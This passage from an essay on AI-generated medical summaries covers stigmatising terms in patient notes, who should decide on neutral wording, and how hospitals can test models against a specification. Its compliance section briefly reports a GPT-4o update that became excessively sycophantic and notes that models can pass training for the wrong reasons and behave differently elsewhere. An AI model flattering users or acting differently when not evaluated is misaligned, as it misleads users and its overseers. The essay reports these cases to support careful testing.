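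For medical records, the procedure seems the best of the three because it deals openly with missing information. It still needs the general principle, since somebody has to judge which opinions a reader needs. A list makes more sense for new text, such as a leaflet or a chatbot's answer about addiction, because there is no source to misrepresent. Wang and colleagues found that a list sharply reduced the share of answers with flagged terms.

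A hospital can put such a procedure in its prompt without waiting for AI companies to adopt one. Under the Model Spec, a developer's explicit instruction overrides the defaults on objectivity and on changing text. A default from the AI company would help where nobody has written such a prompt, as when a relative pastes a discharge letter into a chatbot. But users should be able to override it, since some need a verbatim extract.

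### Who decides what is neutral

Clinicians know best which facts the next clinician needs, but they are poor judges of how a phrase sounds to the person it describes. They routinely write "denies", for example, which most of the women in the survey by Sharko and colleagues took as a sign of disbelief. Patients should therefore have a large say in the wording, and clinicians in the content.

Patients won't all object to the same phrases, and more than a quarter of the women in that survey did not read "denies" as disbelief. A hospital can still replace a phrase that only a minority objects to if another phrase conveys the same information. A doctor learns as much from "reports no chest pain" as from "denies chest pain", and the change takes almost no effort. The objection should have to be stronger when the alternative would hide a fact, as "requires more oxycodone than prescribed" hides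 that a man runs out early.

A rule about how to describe a group shouldn't override what a person in that group wants to be called. Some people in recovery call themselves alcoholics, and others would be hurt to find the word in their notes. A clinician can ask which term a patient prefers, and the record could store the answer. A model without that information should use the recommended term only where it is accurate.

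Preferred terms can acquire stigma too, so a new name for a condition that people look down on will help only for a while. "Mentally retarded" was a clinical term that replaced harsher ones, but it became an insult, and "intellectual disability" replaced it. "Nonadherent" may also be acquiring stigma. Clinicians adopted it partly because "noncompliant" suggests disobedience, yet all four stigma lexicons that Zhou and colleagues compared contain both words.

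Any list of terms that a developer trains into a model can become outdated, and the model may keep using a term after opinion has turned against it. A list in a hospital's prompt is easier to update, but someone has to review it regularly. A rule that asks for neutral description should go out of date more slowly. "He has missed four of his last ten doses" will probably still be acceptable when nobody uses "nonadherent" any more.

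### Checking whether models comply

A model may not follow a rule even when its developer has published it. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports significant gaps. One of its examples is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, despite the company's rule against sycophancy. OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. For instance, training can lag behind a new version of the Model Spec, or a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently elsewhere.

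OpenAI also tests its models against the Model Spec with short scenarios and reports each model's overall compliance. It believes the results show real and broad improvement over time, with a small part of the gain due to judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI calls the results a "low-resolution view" because it has few prompts for such a broad document.

An overall rate reveals little about any one rule. Suppose a test includes five prompts about describing patients and a model passes all five. It could still fail quite often:

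highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A model that fails 45 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of passing all five prompts. A hospital would need about 300 prompts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with the same confidence. The prompts should also resemble the hospital's own notes, since a model that handles "addict" well may still handle scare quotes badly.

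The procedure is easier to check than the principle. Software can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the source, that every link opens the right note, and that the name and date beside a judgment match that note. People would still have to check a sample of summaries for missing facts, emphasis, and reasons described as undocumented that are actually in the record. With a principle, raters must do nearly all the checking, and they may disagree about what is neutral. Software can do all the checking for a list, but a model can pass and still blame the patient in other words.

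If the model also recommends treatment, the hospital should measure the model's decision shift, since the fairness rule implies there shouldn't be one. The hospital should first run each note several times to see how much the answers vary even when the note stays the same.

The tests also need cases in which neutral rewriting would be wrong. For example, a model might receive a hostile note and a request from the patient's lawyer for an exact copy of everything the doctor wrote about her pain. The model passes only if it keeps every "claims" and "insists".
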